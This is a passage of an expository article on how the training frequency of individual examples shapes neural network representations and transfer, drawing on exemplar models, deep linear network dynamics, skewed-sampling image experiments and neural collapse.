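# How the training frequency of individual examples shapes neural network representations, and how far the effects transfer to new categories

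## What exemplar frequency means and how its effects are measured

An exemplar is a single item that a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting numerical weights) trains on, such as a particular cup, person or arithmetic problem. Its training frequency is the number or share of training presentations that show it. Exemplars with the same label form a category, or class. Training frequencies are rarely equal. Web text mentions a few people constantly and most people hardly at all, and one household's photographs repeatedly show the same few mugs. Researchers in machine learning and the psychology of categorization study how this unevenness affects a network's representation, which is the internal activity that an input produces. They also study whether the effect extends beyond the repeated exemplar to other members of its category or to other categories.

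Suppose a training set has 600 images labeled "cup", showing six different cups. An even set has 100 images of each cup, while a skewed set has 210 of one cup and 78 of each of the others. The label, the number of images and the number of cups stay the same, and only each cup's share of the images changes. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues, 2025) used this design for six kinds of object, including chairs and cars. In the skewed sets, one object supplied 35% of its category's images, compared with 16.7% under even sampling. The 35% figure came from head-camera recordings of an infant's mealtimes. Few studies of "frequency" isolate this variable so cleanly, because the word covers at least four different things.

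### Four senses of frequency

An exemplar can recur as an identical input (exact repetition) or in a new input (a varied view). Varied views of a cup might show it from above or half hidden by a cereal box. In language, a varied view might state a fact about one person in new words. Ramirez and colleagues note that earlier discussions of skewed training usually treated repeats as verbatim copies, although two pictures of one cup can differ more than pictures of two different cups.

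The distinction measurably affects human learning. In *Exemplar Variance Supports Robust Learning of Facial Identity*, Murphy, Ipser and colleagues (2015) gave two groups the same viewing time with the faces of eight strangers. Both groups saw 96 presentations of each person, but one group saw 96 different photographs and the other saw six photographs 16 times each. On photographs that neither group had seen, the first group answered 80.8% of trials correctly and the second 72.9%.

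Some cases fall between exact repetition and showing different examples of a class. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) ran experiments with handwritten characters in which a class contained one unchanging image, the same image with new pixel noise each time it was shown, or 20 drawings, each by a different person. Only the unchanging image is exact repetition.

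Linguists distinguish how often one item occurs, its token frequency, from the number of different items that fit a pattern, its type frequency. *Representation and Processing of L2 Compositional Multiword Sequences* gives corpus counts of 12,299 for "an attempt to", 2,102 for "an answer to" and 756 for "an offer to". These counts are token frequencies, and the pattern the phrases share has a type frequency of three in this short list. *Linguistic Rule Generalisation Creates the Same Distributional Structure That Feeds It* reports an artificial-language experiment that varied the two separately. Participants learned two plural rules and then chose between them for new words. Those who had mastered the language slightly preferred a rule they had seen with eight words over one they had seen with four. They also slightly preferred a rule whose four words had skewed frequencies over one whose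 four words appeared equally often.

More exemplars usually mean more variety. Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022), in *How variability shapes learning and generalization*, conclude from work in many fields that variety makes early learning harder but improves later generalization. On that view, showing one cup much more often than others should hurt generalization, so reports that it helps deserve a close look.

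The last sense is category size, the total number of presentations a category receives from all its exemplars. In an imbalanced dataset, the large categories are called head classes and the small ones tail classes. Which sense applies depends on how the data are labeled. A face-recognition network has one class per person, so adding photographs of one woman increases the size of her category. If a network instead sorts animals into dogs and cats, all dogs share a class, and adding photographs of one dog increases that exemplar's frequency.

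### How frequency enters training

A network passes its input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of activities in the layer below, using adjustable weights, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The activities in one layer form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. That point is the input's representation at that layer.

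A classification network assigns a probability to every label. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. It is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.30 if it is 0.1. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training lowers the average loss, which is the sum of p(k) × ℓ(k) over all exemplars, where p(k) is exemplar k's share of the examples and ℓ(k) is its loss. In the skewed cup set, the dominant cup has a share of 35% and each other cup has 13%, so the dominant cup's gradient counts 2.7 times as much as any other cup's.

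Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use a step called attention. They process a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or images. At each position, an attention layer scores the other positions available to it, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and mixes in information from those positions in those proportions. When one proportion is close to one, the layer in effect selects a single token. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) isolates this ability with a regression task in which the answer depends on one token in the input.

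### What an experiment holds constant

Raising one exemplar's share of a category's presentations lowers the combined share of the others. *The distributional properties of exemplars affect category learning and generalization* (Carvalho, Chen and Yu, 2021) tested human learners on categories of invented flowers, with 60 presentations per category. Under the uniform distribution, each of a category's five flowers appeared 12 times, while under a skewed distribution, one flower appeared 40 times and the other four appeared 5 times each. If learners draw the category's boundary differently under the skewed distribution, the cause may be the 28 extra presentations of one flower or the 7 fewer presentations of each of the others.

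Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, distinguish the training budget, which is the total number of examples processed, counting repeats, from the data budget, which is the number of distinct examples. With a training budget of 600 million and a data budget of 25 million, each example is presented 24 times on average. If the training budget is fixed, repeating some examples leaves less room for others. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, quantify this for language models that train on a mixture of specialist text and web text. If the distinct specialist text is a fraction α of the budget and appears e times, it takes up eα of the budget and web text gets the remaining 1 − eα. With α at one tenth, raising e from one to five cuts web text from 90% of training to 50%.

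The alternative is to let the training budget grow, which can change whether repetition appears to help. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs of language models with two baselines: one pass over the same text, and an equally long run on fresh text. Compared with the single pass, a second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as the same amount of new text. Compared with the equally long run on fresh text, every mixture in their controlled test of partial repetition did worse. On some mathematical tasks, though, Charton and Kempe found that repetition helped even at a fixed training budget.

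Conclusions about model size also depend on the experimental design. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same distinct text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of distinct text grew in proportion to the model, it stayed near four on web text. Li and colleagues also found that the best number of repeats fell as models grew if the amount of training data was fixed, but rose slightly if the training budget grew with the model.

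Image datasets involve a similar choice, between more classes and more images per class. *The Do's and Don'ts for CNN-based Face Verification* (2017) calls a face dataset "deep" if it has many images per person and "wide" if it has many people. It reports better results for wide datasets when the total number of images is equal. *SynFace* (2021) likewise reports that, of two synthetic sets with 50,000 images each, the wider one gave face-matching accuracy 4.37 points higher. For general image networks that are pre-trained and then transferred to other tasks, however, *On the Trade-off of Intra-/Inter-class Diversity for Supervised Pre-training* (2023) reports the best results from a balance between the number of classes and the number of samples in each. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of one exemplar's share of its class.

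Two senses of frequency sometimes change together unintentionally. Ramirez and colleagues kept the number of images per category at 250 in their animal-face sets. The even sets had 250 individuals per category with one image each, while the skewed sets had an average of 191.5 individuals. A difference in results could therefore come from the dominant animal or from the smaller number of animals. Their object sets avoid this problem because both conditions have six objects.

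Chai and Xiong provide a cleaner comparison of concentration. They filled either half of a training budget with text shown twice or a third of it with text shown four times. In both arrangements, 75% of the budget is distinct text and 25% is repeats. Concentrating the repeats on the smaller subset caused a small but measurable increase of 0.004 bits per byte in the loss on unseen text. Timing had a much larger effect in their other runs, where replaying each portion of text several times in a row, instead of once per pass, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte with the same number of presentations.

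Frequency is also hard to isolate in natural data because common things differ from rare ones in other ways. Famous countries, for instance, tend to be large. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) addresses this by changing the frequencies directly. Language models that learn to compare countries by area or economic output go through an early phase in which they favour the country mentioned more often. Making the natural text mention each country equally often greatly weakened this phase, and doing the same for the synthetic training questions nearly eliminated it. This is much stronger evidence that frequency has an effect than a correlation between fame and accuracy would be.

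### Power-law distributions

Many natural frequencies follow a power law, in which frequency falls as a power of rank. The best-known case is Zipf's law for words. As *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) explains, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. The general formula, in the form that *Effective Frontiers* (2026) uses, gives the item of rank k among K items the share

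p(k) = k^(−α) / [1^(−α) + 2^(−α) + … + K^(−α)].

The exponent α sets the steepness. At 0 all shares are equal, and at 1 the formula is Zipf's law. For 1,000 categories and a training budget of 100,000 presentations it gives these values:

| Rank | Share, exponent 0 | Share, exponent 1 | Presentations, exponent 0 | Presentations, exponent 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1% | 13.4% | 100 | 13,359 |
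| 10 | 0.1% | 1.34% | 100 | 1,336 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.134% | 100 | 134 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013% | 100 | 13 |

At exponent 1, the ten most common categories account for 39% of training, and 867 of the 1,000 categories each receive less than an even share. In a short run, some may not appear at all. *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (2026) likewise describes learners who encounter a few meanings repeatedly and a long tail of others occasionally or never.

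An effective number of items can summarize such a skew. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) calculates it as the inverse of the probability that two random draws show the same item. That probability is the sum of the squared shares. Six equally common cups count as 6, and the skewed cup set counts as 4.8. The skewed flower category of Carvalho and colleagues counts as 2.1 flowers instead of 5, and the Zipfian column of the table counts as 34 categories instead of 1,000. Experiments described as "skewed training" can therefore differ greatly in how skewed the training is.

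### Comparing representations

The simplest way to compare two representations is to measure the distance between their points. Another is to measure the angle between them, usually expressed as cosine similarity. This is calculated by multiplying the two lists of activities entry by entry, adding the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. The result is 1 for patterns that point the same way and 0 for patterns at right angles. Researchers can use both measures to detect whether training brings the representations of photographs of one cup closer together and moves them away from those of bowls.

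Cosine similarity can also measure how alike two gradients are. Kazdan and colleagues used it to compare the gradient from a document with the gradient from an altered version, such as a translation. In weaker language models, several kinds of alteration left the two gradients no more alike than those of unrelated documents. In more capable models, the two gradients were consistently more alike. So a reworded document acts more like an exact repeat when the network captures meaning better, which makes repetition harder to separate from variation.

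Units in two separately trained networks do not correspond one to one, so direct distances between their patterns mean little. Representational similarity analysis instead computes the distances between patterns for a fixed set of inputs within each network, then compares the two sets of distances. It can also compare the same network at different points in training. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) applies it to 1,000 common words in ten frequency bands to test how soon each band reaches its final arrangement.

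A linear readout measures what information is easily available in a representation. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) froze a network and trained a single linear layer to predict a property, such as shape or colour, from the activities of one of its layers. When they ran the same test on untrained networks, the readout from one image network identified shape and texture with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. High readout accuracy after training is therefore evidence of learning only to the extent that it exceeds the untrained network's accuracy.

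A network may also carry information that it never uses. To test whether it uses the information, researchers record the activity that a cup produces in one layer, run the network on a bowl, and substitute the recorded activity at that layer. If the output changes from "bowl" to "cup", the later layers rely on information in the substituted activity.

### Four transfer distances

Transfer distance is how far a test case is from the training examples. For the network with the dominant cup, the nearest test is a new photograph of that same cup. Murphy and colleagues tested people at this distance, using new photographs of faces the participants had learned. An unfamiliar cup is farther away, because it is a new member of a trained category, and a network that recognizes the known cup may still fail on it. Ramirez and colleagues tested at this distance by excluding two of every eight objects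 from training. They point out that theories of perception have traditionally treated recognizing one object across views (object constancy) and recognizing new members of a kind (categorization) as separate problems.

A more distant test of transfer uses another category that appeared in training, but rarely. Suppose the same network was also trained on ten images of ladles. Something it learned from the cups, perhaps that a change of lighting doesn't change what an object is, might help it with ladles. Giving the same output despite such a change is called invariance. The most distant test uses a category that was absent from training, such as sieves. The network has no learned label for a sieve, so the experimenter has to provide one, either by fitting a new readout to a few labelled sieves or by placing labelled examples in the input of a transformer.

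Chan and colleagues separately tested common classes, rare classes and classes absent from training. The raw accuracies from these tests can't be compared directly because the odds of guessing correctly differed. The model had to choose among as many as 1,600 labels for a trained character, so guessing would succeed about once in 1,600 trials. For a new character it chose between two labels, so guessing would succeed half the time. The experiment also varied the frequency of whole classes, with some characters common and others rare. It is therefore relevant to how a large "cup" category affects sieves, but it did not test the effect of 210 photographs of a single cup.

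## Why frequent examples are learned sooner and told apart better

Repetition can affect categorization without changing how a learner represents anything. In an exemplar model, a type of model from psychology, the learner stores every example it meets and classifies a new item by its similarity to the stored ones. A frequent example has more influence because more copies of it are stored. Exemplar models are a useful baseline for neural networks, because if one reproduces a frequency effect, that effect alone is not evidence that training changed the network's representations.

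### Frequency as a weight on stored examples

In an exemplar model, the probability that a learner puts item x in category A is

P(A | x) = [sum over exemplars j in A of N_j · exp(−c · d(x, j))] / [the same sum over all exemplars].

N_j is how often the learner saw exemplar j, d(x, j) is the distance between x and j in a psychological space, and c sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Nosofsky's *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* weights exemplars by frequency, extending Medin and Schaffer's 1978 model.

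In this example, A exemplars lie at 0 and 4 on a line, a B exemplar lies at 2, and c = 1. The table gives the probability of answering "A" at five positions, before and after the exemplar at 0 becomes five times as frequent.

| Position of the test item | Each exemplar seen once | Exemplar at 0 seen five times |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| 2 (the B exemplar) | 0.21 | 0.45 |
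| 3 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Positions 1 and 3 are equivalent at first, since each lies one unit from an A exemplar, one from the B exemplar and three from the other A exemplar. The extra presentations help much more at position 1 because similarity to the repeated exemplar is exp(−1), or 0.37, there and only exp(−3), or 0.05, at position 3. They also reduce accuracy on the B exemplar, from 79% to 55% with c = 1. With c = 2, the benefit at position 3 nearly vanishes, as the probability rises only from 0.50 to 0.52.

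Only relative frequency matters in this formula. If every exemplar becomes five times as frequent, the factor of five cancels and no probability changes. The distances also stay fixed, so repeating a cup cannot make two kinds of sieve easier to tell apart. Any benefit that transfers from cups to sieves needs a different explanation.

In *Similarity, Frequency, and Category Representations* (1988), Nosofsky taught participants perceptual categories in which some exemplars appeared more often than others. Participants classified the frequent exemplars more accurately and rated them as more typical. Accuracy and typicality ratings also rose for members of the same category that resembled a frequent exemplar, while typicality ratings fell for similar members of the opposing category. An exemplar model that weighted exemplars by their frequency fitted the results well.

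How widely people generalize also depends on where the frequent exemplar falls within the category. Carvalho and colleagues compared their skewed flower categories with one whose most common flower was just as frequent but was in the middle of the range. People generalized more widely from both skewed categories than from the centred one. An exemplar model can probably accommodate this, since extra weight near the edge of a category makes items beyond that edge more similar to the category.

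For recognition memory, the learner in Nosofsky's model judges whether an item is old by summing the item's weighted similarities to all exemplars, whatever their category. This sum is the denominator of the formula above. For an item at position 1, it rises from 0.79 to 2.26 when the exemplar at 0 becomes frequent. An item can therefore be highly familiar without being the clearest member of its category.

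Nosofsky applied the two rules to a 1977 experiment by Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth, in which people sorted descriptions of club members by age, education and marital status. Some frequent descriptions received the highest recognition ratings, but the most extreme classification ratings went to two prototypes that participants had not seen in training. Earlier commentators had taken this as evidence that people store abstractions as well as examples. A pure exemplar model with one adjustable parameter reproduced the order of the ratings with rank correlations of 0.95 for classification and 0.94 for recognition. The model underestimated how familiar people found one unusual description, perhaps because they had paid special attention to the feature value that defined it.

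Larger categories improve classification but make it harder to recognize individual members. In a 1981 experiment by Omohundro that Nosofsky also modelled, people learned dot patterns in categories of 4, 8 and 12 members. A week later, they classified patterns correctly 85%, 87% and 90% of the time, respectively, but picked the old pattern over two new ones 58%, 46% and 43% of the time. In the model, extra members add to an item's similarity to its own category, but they also make new patterns seem familiar.

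The frequency of a whole category also biases people's judgments. In the four experiments of *Frequency Effects in Human Category Learning*, participants tended to place new items in the category they had seen more often, even when the items lay outside the trained range. Prototype models, which compare an item with a category's average, could not reproduce this bias because more samples from the same distribution barely change the average. The best model was an exemplar model, which adds up an item's similarity to each stored example, so that more samples increase the total. It gave recent presentations more weight.

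### Individuals and encounters

The weight N_j can count either encounters or individuals. Meeting one dog five times produces the same five images as meeting five identical-looking dogs once each. If N_j counts encounters, the probability at position 1 in the example is 0.84 in both cases. If it counts individuals, meeting the same dog five times leaves the probability at 0.53.

Barsalou, Huttenlocher and Lamberts (1998), in *Basing Categorization on Individuals and Events*, pointed out that exemplar, prototype and neural network models generally treat each encounter as an independent event. Their experiments indicated that people also track individuals across encounters, form representations of them and use those representations to categorize. In Nosofsky's 1991 comparison, a model with an adjustable frequency weight fitted his data better than one that counted only distinct exemplars or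 one that counted every presentation in full, which suggests that repetitions count, but only partly. If a fivefold repetition had a weight of two, for example, the probability at position 1 would be 0.68.

In standard network training, every photograph of the dominant cup adds a separate term to the loss, and the label "cup" does not indicate whether two photographs show the same object. Repeated photographs of an object can have less effect on training only if the network's representation already places them close together, or if its error on them has already fallen.

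That second possibility differs from the formula. In an exemplar model with fixed weights, the fifth presentation of an example adds as much as the first. *Combining Exemplar-Based Category Representations and Connectionist Learning Rules* (Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley, 1992) tested a network that stores exemplars but learns their links to categories by correcting errors. These corrections shrink as the network's answers improve, so a well-learned exemplar gains little from another repetition.

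There is also some evidence that frequency affects similarity judgments. In *Rating the similarity of simple perceptual stimuli* (2002), participants rated pairs of colour patches before and after an unrelated task that showed some colours ten times as often as others. Afterwards, the rating of a pair depended on which colour came first, in a direction predictable from how often each colour had been shown. This does not establish that the colours moved in the participants' representations, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions, so movement alone could not produce the asymmetry.

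### How frequency sets the speed of learning

A neural network with an internal layer differs from the exemplar model because training changes its distances. The simplest case has one item, one hidden unit and one output. Let w₁ be the weight from the item to the hidden unit and w₂ the weight from the hidden unit to the output. There is no nonlinear function, so the output is u = w₁w₂. The target is a, the item makes up a share p of training, and no other item uses these weights. The item's contribution to the average squared loss is ½p(a − u)². Gradient descent in small steps then gives

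dw₁/dt = p·w₂(a − u) and dw₂/dt = p·w₁(a − u).

If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and each squared weight equals u. The output therefore changes at the rate

du/dt = w₂·dw₁/dt + w₁·dw₂/dt = 2pu(a − u).

Each factor has a simple meaning. The share p determines how often the item contributes a gradient. The factor (a − u) is the remaining error. The factor u appears because each weight's gradient is multiplied by the other weight, so when both are tiny, neither can grow quickly. Learning starts slowly, accelerates, and slows again near the target. Integrating the equation gives the time to go from a starting value u₀ to a final value u_f:

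t = (1/(2pa)) · ln[u_f(a − u₀) / (u₀(a − u_f))].

With a = 1, u₀ = 0.01 and u_f = 0.9, the logarithm is 6.8. An item that makes up half of the training data takes 6.8 units of time, and one that makes up a twentieth takes 68. When the frequent item reaches 0.9, the rare one has only reached 0.02. Someone who tested the network then might conclude that it could not learn the rare item.

However, both items need the same total exposure (frequency times time is 3.4 for each). The rare item is learned more slowly only because its presentations take longer to accumulate. With enough training, both outputs reach a, although in classifiers class frequency can also affect the final geometry.

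This equation is a special case of a result from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013). The paper analyses deep linear networks, which have several layers and no nonlinear functions. It breaks the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent patterns called modes. Each mode links a set of inputs to a set of outputs, and its strength is a number s called a singular value. When the weights start small, the strength u that the network has learned so far for a mode follows du/dt = 2u(s − u), so the time needed to learn the mode is roughly proportional to 1/s.

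That version assumes the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong, which removes frequency differences between items. The more general equations include a matrix of input correlations. In these equations, an item with share p of the training examples and target a has a mode strength of pa, which sets how fast it is learned, but its final output is a instead of pa. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* likewise reports that in a deep linear network the input correlations change the end point of a mode but not its rate of learning.

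Depth mainly affects the shape of the learning curve. A network with a single weight and no hidden unit follows du/dt = p(a − u). Its learning time is still proportional to 1/p, but it doesn't start slowly. When the frequent item in the example reaches 0.9, the rare one has reached 0.21, about ten times its value in the two-layer network. Adding a hidden layer therefore makes a tenfold difference in frequency look much more like the difference between a learned item and an unlearned one.

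Real classifiers use cross-entropy instead of squared error. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the more frequent of two classes reaches any given level of confidence sooner. The proof assumes that each class contains a single input, or inputs at right angles to each other, so it does not account for similarity between classes.

The same order appears in large-scale language training. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) estimates when a language model learns each token and compares this with the token's frequency in the text. Across the whole frequency range, the model learns more frequent tokens earlier, and late in training it learns the rare ones. This is only a correlation in natural text, but it agrees with the theory.

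Learning speed depends on more than frequency, so equally frequent features may not be learned equally well. In the two-layer equation, raising the starting value from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the rare item's learning time from 68 units to 44. A network's starting state can favour some features in a similar way. Hermann and Lampinen trained image networks on data in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well. After training, a linear readout recovered colour almost perfectly but shape much less accurately. Colour had also been easier to read from the untrained network. In other tests, an easy but less reliable feature suppressed a harder, more reliable one.

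### Why a rare item first resembles its group

The equations so far treat each item as if it had nothing in common with the others. Now suppose that n items, each with share p, have the same feature, such as "can move". Each item has its own input weight w, while all of them use one output weight v. The target is 1 and the output is u = vw. Each input weight receives gradients from one item, but the output weight receives them from all n:

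dw/dt = pv(1 − u) and dv/dt = npw(1 − u).

The second equation makes v grow faster. From very small starting weights, v settles at about √n times w, and substitution gives

du/dt = 2p√n · u(1 − u).

The network therefore learns the common feature as if it belonged to one item with frequency p√n. For example, suppose one item makes up 50% of a training set and ten others make up 5% each. The ten share one feature, and every item also has its own feature. If separate hidden units handle each feature, the times to go from 0.01 to 0.9 are as follows.

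| Feature | Strength | Learning time |
|---|---:|---:|
| The frequent item's own feature | 0.50 | 6.8 |
| The feature that ten rare items have in common | 0.16 | 21.5 |
| A rare item's own feature | 0.05 | 67.9 |

Between times 21.5 and 67.9, the network responds to a rare item with the properties of its group and little that is specific to that item. The network learns to treat the frequent item individually before it learns to treat the rare ones as a group.

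The ten rare items are presented as often in total as the frequent one, but their common feature is less than a third as strong because the inputs in the example do not overlap, so the network must learn a separate link from each rare item to the hidden unit. If the ten inputs were identical, the strength would be np, or 0.5. Photographs of different cups fall in between, and the more similar they are to the network, the more training on one helps it learn the others.

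Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed how networks learn items that form a hierarchy. In their small example, a network learns properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The split between animals and plants explains more of the data than the split between bird and fish, so it has a larger singular value and the network learns it sooner. The hidden patterns therefore separate animals from plants before they separate the canary from the salmon. Each item was equally frequent in this example, so the order depended only on how many items had each property.

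The theory also explains a temporary error. While the network still treats the canary and the salmon alike, it predicts more and more strongly that the salmon can fly. This prediction weakens once the network learns to tell birds from fish. Under the same assumptions, a network without a hidden layer never makes this error. A rare item takes longer to separate from its group, so the error should also last longer.

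The same process controls how a new fact about one item spreads to others. Saxe and colleagues taught the network a new property of one item by adjusting only the network's output weights. The property extended to other items in proportion to how similar their hidden patterns were to that item's. Early in training the patterns were very similar, so the property spread widely. Later it spread only to closely related items. Since frequent items separate sooner, a fact about a frequent item should stop spreading to the rest of its group sooner than a fact about a rare one.

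A category can also be too small for the network to learn. In the 2018 theory, this depends on the number of items in the category times the number of features they tend to share, divided by the square root of the product of total items and total features, then multiplied by a measure of how reliable the features are. If the result is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category. This threshold is low. With a reliability of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features passes it among 1,000 items and 1,600 features. Only different items count toward the category's size, so repeating one does not substitute for adding another.

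These derivations require small starting weights and a slow learning rate. They do not describe a network with substantial prior knowledge, such as a pre-trained model being trained on a new domain. Saxe and colleagues found in 2013 that a three-layer network with a nonlinear function followed similar learning curves on a hierarchical task, but they warned that the agreement probably depends on the problem.

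### A deep network trained on skewed frequencies

Singh and McClelland (2020), in *Human-like Learning Framework for Frequency-Skewed Multi-level Classification*, tested these ideas in a 56-layer image network. They used CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes, which are sorted into 20 broader groups. Each class has 500 training images and 100 test images. They randomly ranked the training images within each class and sampled each image with probability proportional to 1/rank. Per million presentations, the most frequent image in a class appeared 1,472 times and the least frequent about three times, whereas even sampling would show every image 20 times. All classes remained equally common, so the experiment varied only the frequency of individual images within each class.

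The network had to output each image's broad group and class. For the five images at ranks 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in each class, it also had to output a label unique to that image. Training lasted 400 simulated days, with 10,000 presentations per day.

The network learned frequent images faster and was more accurate on them at the end of training, though accuracy was still rising when the runs stopped. The researchers assigned the ranks at random and repeated the experiment with three assignments, so the frequent images were probably not just easier. Even the rarest training images, which the network had seen about 12 times in four million exposures, did better than the held-out images, so the network had retained some information about them.

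To measure differentiation, Singh and McClelland examined the input to the output unit for each uniquely labelled image. They compared the input produced by that image with the input produced by other images in its class, in its broad group and in the rest of the dataset. For frequent images, the unit responded more strongly to the right image and less strongly to the others. However, changes in the output units' weights could produce some of this difference without moving the images' representations apart in the hidden layers.

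Sampling images evenly gave far better accuracy on held-out images than skewed sampling, for both classes and broad groups, but the network never learned to identify the individual images. The paper concludes that the skewed distribution favours specific knowledge over general knowledge.

Two features of the design help to explain the size of that trade-off. First, the skew reduces the variety in each class from 500 equally common images to the equivalent of 28, by the effective-number measure introduced earlier. Second, the five individually labelled images supply about 29% of their class's presentations under skewed sampling, compared with 1% under even sampling, so the skewed network spends far more of its training on telling single images apart.

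The tasks competed with each other. When the network learned only the 100 classes under even sampling, it reached 93% accuracy on training images and 88% on test images. Adding the broad groups lowered these figures to 76% and 74%. When it also had to learn the individual labels, class accuracy fell to about 40%. We therefore cannot attribute the skewed network's poor generalization to exemplar frequency alone. Training on the same skewed images without individual labels would be a cleaner test.

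Singh and McClelland then tested whether replay could make up for the skew, an idea from the theory that the hippocampus stores recent experiences and replays them to the slower-learning cortex. After each simulated day, the network received 5,000 more presentations of images it had already been trained on. One scheme sampled these images evenly, and another sampled them at their daytime frequencies. Singh and McClelland's own scheme favoured images that had produced large errors when last presented, especially if that was recent. It multiplied the last loss on an image by t^(−1/6), where t is the time since its last presentation.

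The table shows the area under the learning curve relative to training without replay, averaged over the three datasets. The scores weight each image by its frequency.

| Task | Even replay | Replay at daytime frequencies | Replay by error and recency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Broad group | 1.44 | 1.79 | 1.87 |
| Class | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| Individual image | 1.38 | 1.66 | 2.04 |

Replay at daytime frequencies is the fairest comparison for the authors' scheme because both provide the same number of extra presentations. Much of the gain over no replay comes from this additional training. Choosing images by error and recency adds another 5% for broad groups, 12% for classes and 23% for individual images. This extra benefit was clearest for less frequent labelled images, while the most frequent ones required little extra training. These scores are for training images, and the authors described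 accuracy on held-out images as a serious weakness that future systems would have to address.

### What the order of learning can reveal

If rare items first resemble their group, a language model may learn classes of words before it distinguishes the words within them. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and Transformer LMs*, looked for this order among verbs in GPT-2, an early language model. They tracked the words that the model predicted after verbs of transfer, such as "give" and "sell", and verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk". The two classes became distinguishable about 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to diverge. In a simple model that counted word combinations, the order was reversed. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 tends to learn abstractions first.

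Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, showed that this inference fails. They simulated learners that estimate each verb's following words only from that verb's own occurrences. Nothing learned about "give" can affect "sell", so these learners have no representation of a class. After n observations of a verb, the estimated probability of a following word is

(count of that word + k) / (n + kV),

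where V is the number of possible words, 1,000 in the simulations. The constant k controls how strongly the learner holds to its initial assumption that all words are equally likely. With k = 0.001, a single observation raises a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.50. With k = 1, it raises it only to 0.002.

Changing k reversed the apparent order of learning. With k at 0.1 or less, differences between individual verbs appeared first in at least 98% of the simulations. With k at 0.5, each order occurred in about 40%, and many of the other runs were ties. With k at 1, class differences appeared first in 70% and individual differences in 17%. The pattern was qualitatively the same when some verbs were much more frequent than others.

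The two tests for when learning begins explain the reversal. A learner passes the test for classes when a verb is reliably closer to members of its own class than to outsiders, however small the distances are. It passes the test for individual verbs when the average distance within a class exceeds a fixed threshold. A learner whose estimates all change slowly can pass the first test while every distance is still too small to pass the second. A learner whose estimates change a lot with each observation passes the second almost immediately, because the first few words after each verb differ by chance.

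Research on human categorization has faced a similar problem. Early in learning, people's answers often fit a prototype model better than an exemplar model. *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory* (Hutchinson, Little and Osth, 2026) notes that later studies reproduced this pattern with exemplar representations alone, although some psychologists had taken it as a sign that learners begin with an abstract average.

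Neither result shows that GPT-2 or a human learner is a pure memorizer. The deep linear network learns a common feature through weights that several items share, and Houghton and Kapatsinski accept that transformers may work similarly. They also question whether class knowledge and item knowledge are separable in such a network, since part of what the model learns about "give" is what it has in common with "sell". An intervention would be more informative than the order of two onsets. If extra training on "give" changes the model's predictions for "sell", the two verbs depend on shared weights. The same training would not change the predictions for "sell" in Houghton and Kapatsinski's memorizers.

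## How class frequency sets the final geometry of the representation

In the linear networks described above, a rare item eventually reaches the same output as a frequent one, but in a classifier trained on classes of unequal size, differences between rare and frequent classes can persist. Training usually continues after the classifier labels every training example correctly, because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident. During this late stage, the classes settle into an arrangement in the last hidden layer that depends on how many training examples each class has.

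### Equal classes form a simplex

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern they named neural collapse, which occurs when all classes are the same size. In the last hidden layer, the representations of a class's training examples (their features) shrink toward a single point, the class mean. The class means move to equal distances from their common centre and to equal angles from one another. Each class's classifier vector, the list of weights from the last hidden layer to that class's output unit, comes to point in the same direction as the class mean. The network then in effect assigns each example to the class with the nearest mean.

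The angles between the class means are as wide as equal angles can be. Suppose K vectors of length 1 have the same cosine c between every pair. The squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. This cannot be negative, so c cannot fall below −1/(K − 1). The vectors reach this limit when they form a regular simplex. With three classes, the cosine is −1/2 and the angle is 120 degrees, so the class means form an equilateral triangle, for example with corners at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). With ten classes the angle is 96.4 degrees, and with 100 it is 90.6.

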